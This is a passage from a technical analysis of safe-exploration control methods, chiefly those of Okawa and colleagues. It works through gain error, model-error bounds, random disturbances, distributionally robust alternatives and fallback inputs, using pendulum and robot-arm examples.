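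This condition also requires the input's effect on a constrained quantity to be the same in every state. G(x) must be a known constant wherever a constraint depends on it, even though the papers introduce it as an unknown function of the state. The 2020 assumption is stricter because it bounds every component of the error, so G(x) must equal B in every entry.

Under the 2020 assumptions, the method of Okawa and colleagues therefore lacks the advantage they claim over that of Cheng and colleagues. They repeat the claim in the 2022 paper, where a small part of it holds because B may be inaccurate for quantities that no constraint restricts. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* explicitly treats the input's effect as known, modelling the system as Ax + Bu plus an unknown function of the state alone.

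B is hard to know exactly, even for a pendulum. The effect of torque on speed is 3T_s/(mℓ²), so the designer must know the product of the mass and the squared length exactly. If the rod might be 5 per cent shorter than its stated length, the true effect could be 11 per cent larger than the modelled one. The error then has no finite bound, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

A real robot arm of this kind has the same difficulty, because a voltage at one joint also accelerates the other, by an amount that depends on the angle between the links. In an appendix, Okawa and colleagues drop this coupling because it is small compared with the other terms. They drop it from both the simulated arm and the linear model, so G and B are identical. If the coupling were at most a tenth of the second joint's inertia term, the gain error for the first joint would be up to about a tenth of the modelled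 effect.

The appendix also omits a force proportional to the square of a joint's speed, and justifies this for speeds near 1 radian per second. The constraints allow speeds up to 6 radians per second, at which the force is 36 times as large. The force has no upper bound over all possible speeds, so a model without it would violate the assumption even if the input gain were exact.

### A rule that allows for gain error

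The published papers do not treat gain error separately, but the derivation of the spread needs only a small change to include it. Suppose the designer knows two bounds. The drift error moves the quantity restricted by constraint j by at most δ, and ‖h_jᵀ(G(x) − B)‖ is at most γ. With u = μ + v as before, the next value of the restricted quantity is

h_j·(Ax + Bμ) + h_j·(f(x) − Ax) + h_jᵀ(G(x) − B)μ + h_jᵀG(x)v

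The controller can compute the first term. The drift error in the second is at most δ. The third is the effect of the gain error on the mean input, and it is at most γ‖μ‖. Only the last term is random. The controller has already measured x, so G(x) is a fixed matrix, though an unknown one, and the term is exactly normal. Its standard deviation is σ‖h_jᵀG(x)‖, which is at most σ(‖h_jᵀB‖ + γ). The constraint therefore holds with probability at least q if

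σ ≤ (d_j − h_j·(Ax + Bμ) − δ − γ‖μ‖) / (Φ⁻¹(q)(‖h_jᵀB‖ + γ))

provided that the numerator is positive. Gain error thus appears twice. It reduces the margin in proportion to the mean input, and it increases the divisor because each unit of exploration may move the state further than the model predicts.

In the two-state example at (5, 5) with μ = −2, the model predicts x₁ = −0.5, so the lower limit is nearer, with a margin of 9.1 and a permitted σ of 4.07. If the true effect of the input could differ from 1 by up to 0.2, the margin falls to 8.7 and the divisor rises by a fifth. The permitted σ then falls to 3.24, mostly because of the larger divisor.

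| Bound on the gain error, γ | Permitted σ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.07 |
| 0.05 | 3.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.62 |
| 0.2 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1.59 |

In the last row, the gain error is as large as the input's modelled effect, so the input might do nothing. The rule still permits exploration, but the designer could no longer rely on a fallback input to push the state in the intended direction.

Suppose the controller ignores gain error and uses σ = 4.07. If the true gain is 1.2 and the drift error is at its worst, the next x₁ falls below −10 with probability 0.037, about three times the 0.013 permitted for that limit.

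For the pendulum whose length is uncertain by 5 per cent, γ is about 0.016 radians per second per newton-metre. Allowing for a rod 5 per cent shorter also raises the bound on the effect of gravity from 0.735 to 0.774. At 4 radians per second with zero mean torque, the permitted spread falls from 4.3 to 3.8 newton-metres. This is a modest reduction of about an eighth, and it keeps the guarantee valid despite an ordinary measuring error.

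With a single input, the rule is exact when the mean input moves the state towards the limit, because a larger gain both brings the mean state closer to the limit and widens the scatter. When the mean input moves the state away from the limit, the rule is too cautious, because it assumes a weak gain for the mean and a strong gain for the scatter, and the gain cannot be both. The controller can instead test the constraint at the smallest and largest possible gains. At (5, 5) with μ = −1, this raises the permitted σ from 3.32 to 3.47.

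### Using the actuator's limits instead

Real actuators can deliver only limited inputs, which suggests another way to get a finite bound. If no input can exceed u_max in size, the total model error is at most δ + γu_max, and the original rule applies with this larger bound. When there is one input, cutting off the extreme draws does not add violations, as long as the actuator can deliver the mean input and the mean has a positive margin.

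This approach usually permits a smaller spread than the repaired rule. With u_max = 15 and γ = 0.2, the error bound in the example rises from 0.4 to 3.4, and the permitted σ at μ = −2 is 2.73, compared with 3.24 under the repaired rule. The fixed bound assumes the largest possible input at every step, even when the controller is very unlikely to draw it. It permits a larger spread than the repaired rule only if the actuator's limit is below about 9.2.

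*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) also keeps the inputs within a bounded region. The work, done at Google, was on cooling data centres, where engineers know an input that is safe but expensive, such as running the fans and water flow very high. The method starts from such an input and gradually enlarges a ball of permitted inputs around it. The true system is linear, but both A and B are uncertain. The estimated matrices lie within ε of the true ones with high probability, and the method accepts an input only if it is safe for every model within ε of the estimate.

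For one step and one state variable, the worst model in this set adds ε times the length of the combined vector (x, u) to the prediction. With ε = 0.05, the state (5, 5) and an input of −2, it adds 0.37, nearly as much as the sine error in the two-state example. For a limit on one variable, the repaired rule can use the same description of uncertainty if ε‖(x, μ)‖ replaces δ + γ‖μ‖ and ε replaces γ in the divisor. The allowance then grows with the state's distance from the origin, where errors in A have no effect.

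### Gain error in related methods

The same issue arises with control barrier functions, which restrict the input at each moment to keep the state in a safe set. Alan and colleagues distinguish additive uncertainty, which does not depend on the input, from multiplicative uncertainty, which scales with it. Because of multiplicative uncertainty, several of the allowances they list grow with the size of the input.

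That dependence makes it harder to choose an input. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) covers actuators whose response lies between two known slopes. Finding the smallest safe change to a command becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem with limits on the lengths of vectors. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (2022) replaces these conic limits with linear ones when the uncertainty comes from a set of unknown parameters, which allows a simpler solver. The spread rule avoids this difficulty because μ is already fixed when the spread is chosen, so γ‖μ‖ is a constant to subtract.

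Gain error matters more when the spread has a different width in different directions. In the earlier example of two heaters, the policy can freely raise one output while lowering the other only if the heaters have identical effects. Suppose one unit of either output raises the temperature by one unit, γ is 0.05, and the temperature limit permits a standard deviation of 1 for the sum of the outputs. If the standard deviation is 5 in the direction that raises one output and lowers the other, the true temperature could vary 4 per cent more than the model predicts. If it is 50, the temperature could vary 2.7 times as much as predicted. The designer can therefore base the cap on exploration in that direction on γ instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

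### A bound for the current state is enough

A one-step prediction does not need the worst error over all states, which the papers use. The controller measures x before it draws the input, so only the error at that x can affect the next state. The derivation remains valid if δ_j is a function of the state, δ_j(x), that the controller evaluates at each step.

For the pendulum, the effect of gravity on the speed is at most 0.735 times the angle from upright, and never more than 0.735. At 4 radians per second with zero mean torque, the single bound for all states allows a σ of 4.3 newton-metres at every angle, while the bound for the current state allows 5.6 at 0.5 radians and 6.3 at 0.2 radians. The difference is greatest near upright, where the controller is trying to bring the rod.

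The prediction must be linear in the input but need not be linear in the state, so it can also include whatever the designer knows about f. If the designer knows the gravity term to within 10 per cent, the controller can add its estimated value to the prediction. The remaining error is then at most 0.074 radians per second, and it reduces the spread by 0.25 newton-metres instead of 2.5. Using a matrix A to predict the effect of the state is still convenient for planning several steps ahead, and a sequence of fallback inputs needs bounds for states that the controller has not yet reached.

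State-dependent bounds also handle the speed-squared force in the robot arm, since that force is finite at any measured speed. They do not remove the problem with gain error, because the input is unbounded even when the state is measured. The controller therefore still needs the terms in γ, although γ can also depend on the state.

### When the bound is too small

Suppose the true error exceeds its bound by r in the direction of constraint j, and this constraint determines the spread. The controller has left room for Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations, but the excess error takes up some of that room. The guaranteed probability for the constraint falls from q to

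Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r / (σ‖h_jᵀB‖))

Since σ‖h_jᵀB‖ equals the margin m_j divided by Φ⁻¹(q), the same probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(q)(1 − r/m_j)). The loss therefore depends on how large the excess is compared with the margin. In the two-state example at (5, 5), suppose the error in x₁ reaches 0.8 instead of 0.4, so that r = 0.4:

| Mean input μ | Margin | σ | Guaranteed probability for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
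| 0 | 8.1 | 3.62 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.83 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.923 |
| 7.7 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | almost 0 |

The intended probability is 0.987 in every row. Far from the limit, the room left for exploration absorbs most of the extra error. Close to the limit, the controller has made σ so small that almost no room is left. The small spread protects the system from exploration but not from model error, so an error the controller did not expect pushes nearly every draw past the limit.

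The violations are smaller where they are more frequent. With μ = 8, almost every draw crosses the limit, but x₁ ends up near 10.3. With μ = 0, fewer than 2 per cent of draws cross it, and those that do exceed it by 1.3 on average. Extra error of r shifts the next value by at most r, so the original probability still applies if the limit is relaxed from d_j to d_j + r. Whether frequent small violations matter depends on the equipment. A server room that is slightly too warm for one step may come to no harm, but a part that breaks at its limit will break however small the violation is.

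Alan and colleagues show the effect of a bound that is too small or too large, using an upright pendulum pushed sideways by a force of up to 2 newtons. The state leaves the safe set if the controller assumes half the true bound, and stays in a smaller part of the set than necessary if it assumes twice the true bound. For a given shortfall in the bound, they derive a larger set that the state will not leave. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) reaches a similar result for errors in the applied input. The original guarantee still holds when these errors are small, but when they are larger, the state is guaranteed only to stay within an enlarged safe set. In both cases the guarantee for the enlarged set covers all later times, whereas the relaxed limit d_j + r for Gaussian exploration covers only a single step.

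A designer who doubts the bound could add r to δ_j, which restores the intended probability but reduces σ by 0.18 at every state in the example. The designer could instead stop exploring while the margin is still positive, as the Fujitsu patent allows. To keep the probability for this limit at 0.95 or more despite an excess of r, exploration must stop when the margin falls below 3.8r, or about 1.5 for r = 0.4. Stopping early does not reduce σ far from the limits, but the controller uses its fallback input more often, and that input also relies on an error bound.

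Okawa and colleagues did not test a wrong bound in either Fujitsu paper. In each simulation, they wrote the system's equations and took the exact bound from them, so the results are evidence for the method only when its assumptions are correct.

### Bounds from a learned model

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, estimate the unknown dynamics from data instead of assuming a fixed bound on them. Their regression method returns a normal distribution for the unknown dynamics at each state and input, with a larger variance where the data are sparse. They then plan a whole trajectory to explore uncertain regions while keeping the predicted probability of a constraint violation low.

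The probability therefore comes from different sources in the two methods. In the Gaussian policy, the controller generates the randomness and assumes the worst case for the unknown dynamics. Nakka and colleagues choose a deterministic input at each moment and use randomness to represent what the learned model does not know. Because they restrict the inputs to a bounded set, the unknown part can depend on the input, and gain error does not make the bound infinite.

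They use a condition that holds for every distribution with the predicted mean and variance, because nonlinear motion over many steps distorts a normal distribution. This condition replaces the quantile factor with √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the permitted probability of violation. For ε = 0.05, the factor is 4.36 instead of 1.64. For the probability used in the two-state example, it is 8.83 instead of 2.24, which would reduce σ at (5, 5) from 3.62 to 0.92. The Gaussian policy avoids this reduction because its constraint applies only to the next state, whose random part is exactly normal.

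The guarantee of Nakka and colleagues also depends on an error bound, but their bound holds only with high probability. They prove that errors in the learned model can shift each linear limit. The shifted limit resembles the relaxed limit d_j + r, except that their shift covers errors along the whole trajectory and shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

A simulation by Nakka and colleagues shows how much such errors can matter. A 17-kilogram model of a spacecraft with eight thrusters moved across a plane with unknown friction and had to avoid a wall and a circular obstacle, with a permitted risk of 0.05. After collecting 40 data points near the start, the method alternated between planning, moving and learning for 15 rounds. In each round, they counted collisions over 1,000 trials without additional protection.

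| Type of trajectory | Collisions in the first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to gather information | 227 | 107 |
| Planned to save fuel | 51 | 38 |
| Planned with the original model, ignoring uncertainty | 699 | 563 |

Planning with uncertainty prevented most of the collisions, but exploratory trajectories still collided in more than a tenth of the trials at the end. The chance constraint permits a 5 per cent risk at each moment, while the table gives the rate for whole trajectories, so a rate above 5 per cent does not by itself contradict the constraint. Nakka and colleagues nevertheless attribute the collisions to errors in the learned model and to thrusters that reached their maximum output. They add a safety filter based on a control barrier function, which steered the vehicle around the obstacles in the 20 trials they plot.

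The Gaussian rule could also use a bound that holds only with high probability. If the bound fails with probability α, the chance of violating a constraint at a given step rises by at most α. However, a bound that is too small tends to stay too small until someone corrects it. A 2 per cent chance of a wrong bound could therefore mean that one machine in fifty runs without its guarantee from the first step.

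## Random disturbances and the margin they use up

At a given state and input, the model error is a fixed number that the designer does not know, so the rule uses the worst value within the bound. A random disturbance, such as wind gusting against a turbine blade, changes at every step, and a designer with enough recordings knows roughly how often each size occurs. The disturbance can therefore count towards the permitted risk, together with the exploration, instead of having its worst value subtracted from the margin. Okawa and colleagues (2022) do this for a disturbance w that follows a normal distribution with known mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w.

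### A shared allowance

With the disturbance included, the next value of the quantity that constraint j restricts is

h_j·(Ax + Bμ + μ_w) + h_j·e(x, u) + h_j·Bv + h_j·(w − μ_w)

The mean of the disturbance shifts the prediction, so the margin becomes

m_j = d_j − h_j·(Ax + Bμ + μ_w) − δ_j

The last two terms are random with mean zero. If they are independent and normal, their sum is normal and their variances add. Let s_j be the standard deviation of h_j·w, so that s_j² = h_jᵀΣ_w h_j. With the same σ for every input, the total variance is σ²‖h_jᵀB‖² + s_j², and constraint j holds with probability at least q if

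σ ≤ √((m_j / Φ⁻¹(q))² − s_j²) / ‖h_jᵀB‖

The constraint allows a total standard deviation of m_j / Φ⁻¹(q). Because variances add, a small disturbance barely reduces the standard deviation left for exploration. A disturbance that takes up half of the allowed standard deviation leaves 87 per cent of it for exploration, and one that takes up nine tenths leaves 44 per cent. Once s_j reaches the whole allowance, no positive σ satisfies the condition. Exploration therefore stops when the margin falls to Φ⁻¹(q)s_j, whereas without a disturbance it would continue until the margin reached zero.

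Okawa and colleagues write the condition for a general covariance matrix Σ. The disturbance then only subtracts s_j² from the right-hand side of each inequality. The inequalities remain linear in Σ, so the convex method for choosing the shape of the spread still works.

### The pendulum with a steady push

For the one-metre rod, the input gain is again 0.15 radians per second per newton-metre, and the error bound is 0.735 radians per second. At each step, the disturbance adds a random amount to the speed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 radians per second. It also adds a random amount to the angle, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 radians, but this does not affect the next speed.

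The mean is large. It equals a constant torque of 3.3 newton-metres, two thirds of what it takes to hold the rod horizontal.

Suppose the rod is at rest and the mean torque is zero. The margin to the upper limit is 6 − 0.5 − 0.735 = 4.765. The quantile factor is 2.24 at the first step, as in the two-state example, and rises slowly to about 2.42 over 100 steps to allow for imperfect returns to the safe set. Dividing the margin by 2.24 gives an allowed standard deviation of 2.13 radians per second. Removing the disturbance's variance of 0.01 barely changes this, and dividing by 0.15 gives a permitted spread of 14.2 newton-metres. The same calculation at other speeds shows how the mean and the variance of the disturbance contribute:

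| Speed (radians per second) | σ without disturbance | σ with its mean only | σ with mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | none |

The disturbance's mean reduces the margin by 1.5 newton-metres at every speed, just as a larger error bound would. Its variance matters only near the top of the speed range. The disturbance uses 0.2 per cent of the allowed variance at rest, 9 per cent at 4 radians per second and 71 per cent at 4.5. Above 4.54 radians per second, the policy cannot explore around a mean torque of zero.

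Exploration can continue at higher speeds if the policy brakes. At 5.5 radians per second with a mean torque of −10, the predicted speed and permitted spread are the same as at 4 radians per second with zero mean torque. The steady push also makes the two limits unequal. It slows the rod when the rod turns in the negative direction, so exploration around zero torque can continue down to −5.54 radians per second.

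Stopping early also makes the controller less sensitive to an underestimated error bound. Without a disturbance, the spread shrinks to zero along with the margin, and even a slight underestimate then makes violations almost certain. Here the controller never explores with a margin below 0.224. At that margin, the upper limit would still hold with probability 0.93 if the true error exceeded its bound by a tenth.

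### The 2022 simulations

Okawa and colleagues tested the rule on the pendulum and on a two-joint robot arm. The pendulum starts at rest, hanging straight down. The arm starts at rest with both joint angles at 180 degrees, and its cost is lowest at 0 degrees for one joint and 150 for the other. Each joint has an upper and a lower speed limit, so the arm has four constraints. Its quantile factor starts at 2.49.

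In one step, one volt changes the first joint's speed by 0.88 radians per second and the second's by 1.44. The disturbances are milder than the pendulum's, with means of −0.1 and 0.05 radians per second and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. When the joints are at rest and the mean voltages are zero, the rule permits standard deviations of about 2.2 volts for the first joint and 1.5 for the second. Nearly all the reduction comes from gravity.

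The learner was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks. One estimates the future cost of applying a given input in a given state. The other supplies the mean input and is trained to lower that estimated cost. The controller adds the random part to this mean before applying the input. Both networks learn from stored experience, with room for 500,000 steps. A run produces 10,000, so even the earliest trials remain in use until the end.

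For comparison, Okawa and colleagues combined DDPG with their 2020 method, which has no disturbance term. They ran each method ten times on each system, with 100 episodes of 100 steps in every run, and required the limits to hold with probability 0.95. The cumulative cost fell under both methods on both systems, but only the new method kept the state within its limits in at least 95 per cent of episodes at every step.

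Each of these frequencies comes from 1,000 episodes. If the true probability were exactly 0.95 at every step, roughly half of the 100 frequencies would fall below 0.95 by chance. None did, which suggests that the true probability is somewhat higher. This is plausible because the rule is designed for the worst case, in which gravity always pushes toward a violation as hard as it can. However, each frequency combines episodes from all the policies in a run, so a higher rate of violations in early episodes could go unnoticed. This makes it a weaker check than testing each policy separately, and the theorem's guarantee of 0.95 applies to each policy.

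The comparison also changes two things at once. The older method ignored the disturbance when it chose the spread, and it applied zero input whenever it judged exploration unsafe. The new method uses a fallback input that counteracts the speed. Either defect alone can cause violations on the pendulum:

- At 5 radians per second with a mean torque of zero, the older rule, used with the factor 2.24, still permits a spread of 0.8 newton-metres. With gravity at its worst, the next speed averages 6.2 and exceeds the limit 94 per cent of the time.
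- At 5.5 radians per second the older rule stops exploring and applies zero torque. Gravity alone can then raise the speed to 6.2, even in still air.

Two more sets of runs would have separated the causes, one using the old spread rule with the new fallback and the other using the new spread rule with zero input as the fallback. The arm could partly separate them without those runs, because zero voltage keeps its second joint within its limits from any permitted speed. Friction cuts that joint's speed by a fifth at each step, and the joint's gravity term is small. Violations of its limits under the older method would therefore point to the neglected disturbance. But Okawa and colleagues report how often all the limits held together, so their results do not show which joint failed.

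The simulations also do not measure how much the rule slows learning, because neither system was run without protection or with a fixed spread. The simulated disturbance had exactly the distribution assumed in the controller's design.

### Wrong means, variances and correlations

Real disturbances will differ from the assumed distribution, and some differences matter more than others. The table below gives the probability that the pendulum exceeds its upper limit at the next step, with zero mean torque, worst-case gravity, and a spread chosen for the assumed disturbance. The permitted probability is 1.3 per cent.

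| True disturbance | At rest | At 4 radians per second | At 4.5 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Mean 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Laplace distribution, same mean and variance | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Normal, but fully correlated with the exploration | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Far from the limit, the controller's exploration affects the system much more than the disturbance does, so errors about the disturbance hardly matter. Close to the limit, assuming the wrong mean or variance does far more harm than assuming a normal distribution when the disturbance follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

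Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, which studies model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again. In their simulation, a small quadrotor flies into the corner between a wall and the floor while wind pushes it towards both. They varied the mean, variance and distribution shape of the wind's effect, running 2,000 flights per case. Four shapes, including a heavy-tailed one and one with two peaks, gave similar results, but errors in the mean and variance made a standard controller exceed its risk limit.

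Their result on shape may not carry over to the spread rule. Their risk limit covers the worst 20 per cent of outcomes, where the far tail matters less than it does at 1.3 per cent. Also, the spread rule applies to one disturbance at a time, while the quadrotor's deviation from its plan is a sum of many past disturbances, and such sums tend to look normal even if the individual disturbances do not.

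Sun and colleagues also tried assuming a larger variance. This lowered the risk but did not compensate for a wrong mean when the error was large. The spread rule can handle an uncertain mean directly by subtracting its possible error from the margin, as with δ_j. The error counts only once because the controller starts from the measured state at every step.

When a constraint combines several state variables, the correlations in Σ_w also matter. Suppose a limit applies to the average temperature of two rooms, and the designer assumes that draughts affect them independently. If one open door cools or warms both rooms equally, the true standard deviation of the average is 41 per cent larger than assumed.

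### Disturbances that depend on the input or on the past

Adding the variances assumes that the disturbance is independent of the exploratory part of the input. This assumption is safe for wind, because the controller's random number generator produces the exploration. It is doubtful when the disturbance comes from the actuator, as when a motor runs less smoothly at high torque.

If the two are correlated but still jointly normal, the worst case is full correlation, in which their standard deviations add. The controller can guard against it by using

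σ ≤ (m_j / Φ⁻¹(q) − s_j) / ‖h_jᵀB‖

This lowers the spread from 14.2 to 13.5 newton-metres when the pendulum is at rest, and from 2.2 to 1.6 when it is moving at 4 radians per second. The speed at which exploration stops does not change.

Okawa and colleagues assume only that the disturbance and the exploration are uncorrelated, but their proof requires them to be independent, or at least jointly normal, because the sum of two uncorrelated normal variables may not be normal. For the pendulum at 4.45 radians per second, exploration and disturbance each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a loose contact either doubles the random part of the torque or cancels it, with equal probability, the disturbance is still normal, has the assumed variance and is uncorrelated with the exploration, but the risk of crossing the limit is 2.8 per cent instead of 1.3 per cent.

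Gusts often last longer than a twentieth of a second, so successive disturbances may also be correlated. Suppose the correlation from one step to the next is 0.8, and the last disturbance was two standard deviations above its mean. The expected value of the next one is then 0.66 instead of 0.5, and at 4.5 radians per second the risk rises to 11 per cent. A run of strong pushes is one way the rod gets near its limit, so such states are not rare. The guarantee of Sun and colleagues also requires independent disturbances, and they leave correlation over time to future work.

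### The price of not knowing the shape

Okawa and colleagues remark that their method could handle other disturbances if a similar sufficient condition exists. Nakka and colleagues apply one such condition, which is distribution-free, to their learned model. It comes from Cantelli's inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) and replaces the quantile factor with √(q/(1 − q)), which is 8.83 instead of 2.24 at the pendulum's value of q. *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (2014) gives the two factors as alternatives for the same constraint. Applied to the total standard deviation, the larger factor reduces the spread at rest from 14.2 to 3.5 newton-metres and stops exploration at 3.9 radians per second.

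*A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2024) describes this inequality as usually conservative. However, Nakka and colleagues use a result showing that the condition is exact when only the mean and variance are known, so no smaller factor works for every distribution. The distribution that requires the full factor has two values. For the pendulum, it is a disturbance that stays 0.011 radians per second below its mean at almost every step and jumps 0.88 above it about once in 79 steps. This is plausible for a machine that something occasionally bumps. Smaller jolts of 0.22 radians per second could occur at one step in six without exceeding the assumed variance. The normal rule would then permit exploration, or rely on its fallback, at margins that every jolt uses up.

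Applying 8.83 to the total is nevertheless wasteful, because the exploration is certainly normal and only the disturbance is in doubt. The controller can divide the permitted risk between them, as it does between constraints. If the exploration may use a risk of r₁ and the disturbance r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 1 − q, constraint j holds with probability q when

σ‖h_jᵀB‖ Φ⁻¹(1 − r₁) + s_j √((1 − r₂)/r₂) ≤ m_j

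With the best division, the permitted spread at rest is 9.4 newton-metres, more than two and a half times the 3.5 above. This condition does not require independence either, so it also applies to the loose contact. Close to the limit, almost all the scatter comes from the disturbance, so the condition does not help there and exploration still stops at 3.9 radians per second.

One advantage of the distribution-free factor, 8.83, is that it also limits the average size of the worst outcomes. For normal scatter, constraining this average, called CVaR, instead of the violation probability raises the factor from 2.24 to 2.58. When only the mean and variance are known, Sun and colleagues' formula for the worst-case CVaR contains the same factor as the probability condition, so the factor stays at 8.83.

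### Between a known shape and none

Designers usually know more about a disturbance than its mean and variance, and several recent papers on safe learning and control use this knowledge. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes bounded, sub-Gaussian noise. Sub-Gaussian noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated standard deviation. A standard bound for such noise gives a factor of √(2 ln(1/(1 − q))), or 2.96, in the spread rule. This is much closer to the 2.24 for normal noise than to the 8.83 required when only the mean and variance are known. Any disturbance that always stays within c of its mean is sub-Gaussian, with c as the stated standard deviation.

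Recorded disturbances can remove the need for any assumption about the shape of their distribution. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) uses samples, for instance from historical data, to meet a joint chance constraint, but assumes the dynamics are known. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) derives guarantees that hold with a chosen confidence once there are enough samples.

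In a simple version for the spread rule, the designer uses the largest of 472 independent recordings of the disturbance as the allowance for it. If the disturbance may use half of the permitted risk, this allowance is valid with 95 per cent confidence. For a normally distributed disturbance, the allowance would typically be about 0.3 radians per second, and the permitted spread at rest about 12 newton-metres. The recordings are difficult to obtain because the controller observes only the sum of the disturbance and the model error. The designer therefore needs a situation in which the model error is known, such as a rod hanging straight down.

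A designer can also assume that the true distribution is close to a normal one. Sun and colleagues compare two ways to define "close". The Gelbrich distance depends only on the means and covariances, so it allows distributions of any shape. For a single quantity, it is √((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²). The type-2 Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one into the other.

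The Gelbrich and Wasserstein versions both add the permitted distance divided by √(1 − q) to the required margin, but they multiply the standard deviation by different factors. At the pendulum's risk level, the factor is 8.83 for the Gelbrich version and 2.58 for the Wasserstein version. The table compares the options for a permitted distance of 0.014, which is 14 per cent of the disturbance's standard deviation. Sun and colleagues chose a radius of about the same relative size.

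| What the designer knows about the disturbance | Permitted σ at rest | Exploration stops at (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact normal distribution | 14.2 | 4.54 |
| Within 0.014 of that distribution (Wasserstein) | 12.0 | 4.38 |
| Sub-Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.1 | 10.7 | 4.47 |
| Mean and variance, with the risk divided | 9.4 | 3.88 |
| Mean and variance, with 8.83 for the total | 3.5 | 3.88 |
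| Mean and variance within 0.014 (Gelbrich) | 3.4 | 3.76 |

The Wasserstein version seems the best choice for a roughly normal disturbance, because it allows for some error in the mean, variance and shape with a loss of 15 per cent at rest. It does not cover rare large jolts unless the designer permits a larger Wasserstein distance.

In the quadrotor simulation, the difference between the two was smaller. The Gelbrich controller stayed a steady 0.45 metres from the wall, compared with 0.10 metres for the standard controller. Its cost was 17 to 18 per cent higher than the standard controller's, and the Wasserstein version's was about 15 per cent higher. With heavy-tailed wind at the edge of the permitted set, the standard controller exceeded the CVaR limit, but its highest violation frequency was 14 per cent, below the 20 per cent that the underlying chance constraint allows. The extra cost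 therefore came from meeting the CVaR limit, which is stricter than a limit on violation probability.

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) applies related ideas to a policy that learns from demonstrations. Its safe set is defined by linear limits like those in the spread rule, and it replaces the chance constraint with a CVaR condition, which is convex and accounts for the tail. This condition is difficult to apply mainly because the true distribution of the state is unknown.

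In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the disturbance simply adds to the next state. Their noise may depend on the state and the input, which would cover the unsteady motor. At each step, their controller simulates many noisy trajectories and finds the latest time it can switch to a backup policy with acceptable risk. They tested it on simulated vehicles, including a racing car and a fighter jet.

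To allow for a wrong noise distribution, Cherenson and colleagues assume that the assumed distribution can be turned into the true one by moving each outcome a distance of at most β. This assumption would add β‖h_j‖ to the error bound in the spread rule. It covers a wrong mean or a small bounded change, but not a normal disturbance with a wrong variance. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger, outcomes far out in the tail have to move arbitrarily far, so no finite β is large enough.

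## When no spread is safe, and what the guarantee covers

The rule for the spread gives no answer in two situations. The policy's mean input may leave too small a margin for any exploration, or an unlucky draw may already have carried the state past a limit. The controller therefore switches between three kinds of input:

- If the state is in the safe set and every margin is large enough, the controller explores. It draws the input from the Gaussian policy with the permitted spread.
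- If the state is in the safe set but some margin is too small, it applies a "stay" input, which has no random part and keeps the state in the safe set.
- If the state is outside the safe set, it starts a sequence of "back" inputs, which return the state within τ steps.

A margin is large enough if it is positive and, in the 2022 version, also leaves room for the disturbance. Because the margin depends on the policy's mean, a stay input may be necessary even when the system is far from every limit. For example, if the pendulum is at rest and the policy's mean torque is 35 newton-metres, the predicted speed is too close to the limit of 6 radians per second, and the controller discards the policy's input.

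### The 2020 assumptions

In the 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues assume that both fallbacks exist. They set the stay input to zero, assuming that a zero input always keeps a safe state safe. They also assume that the designer knows a sequence of back inputs that is certain to return the system to a safe state within τ steps, from any state and at any time.

The first assumption holds for the two-state example because, with zero input, the next x₁ is 0.3x₁ − 0.4 sin x₂, which cannot exceed 3.4 in size if x₁ is within its limit of 10. They justify the assumption differently, by showing that the system without input is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, and that it leaves the origin in place. They add that the safe set is convex and contains the origin. This argument is not sufficient in general. The map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, 0) is also a contraction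 that leaves the origin in place, but it moves the safe state (0, 100) to (50, 0), which is beyond the limit on x₁.

The back inputs in this example steer the system toward the starting state (5, 5). The linear model has two state variables and one input, so reaching a chosen point takes two steps. Okawa and colleagues therefore set τ = 2. From (11, 0), the first input is about −2.5 and the second about 4.8. Model errors in the two steps can move the final x₁ by at most 0.52, so the sequence ends inside the limits.

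Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that few systems stay safe with no input. They suggest adding an inner feedback loop, designed from what is already known about the system, so that the combined system meets the assumption. When the learner's input is zero, the inner controller then runs unmodified.

### Fallback inputs from linear conditions

The 2022 paper replaces both assumptions with conditions that a designer can check. An input u qualifies as a stay input if, for every constraint,

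d_j − h_j·(Ax + Bu + μ_w) − δ_j ≥ Φ⁻¹(q) s_j

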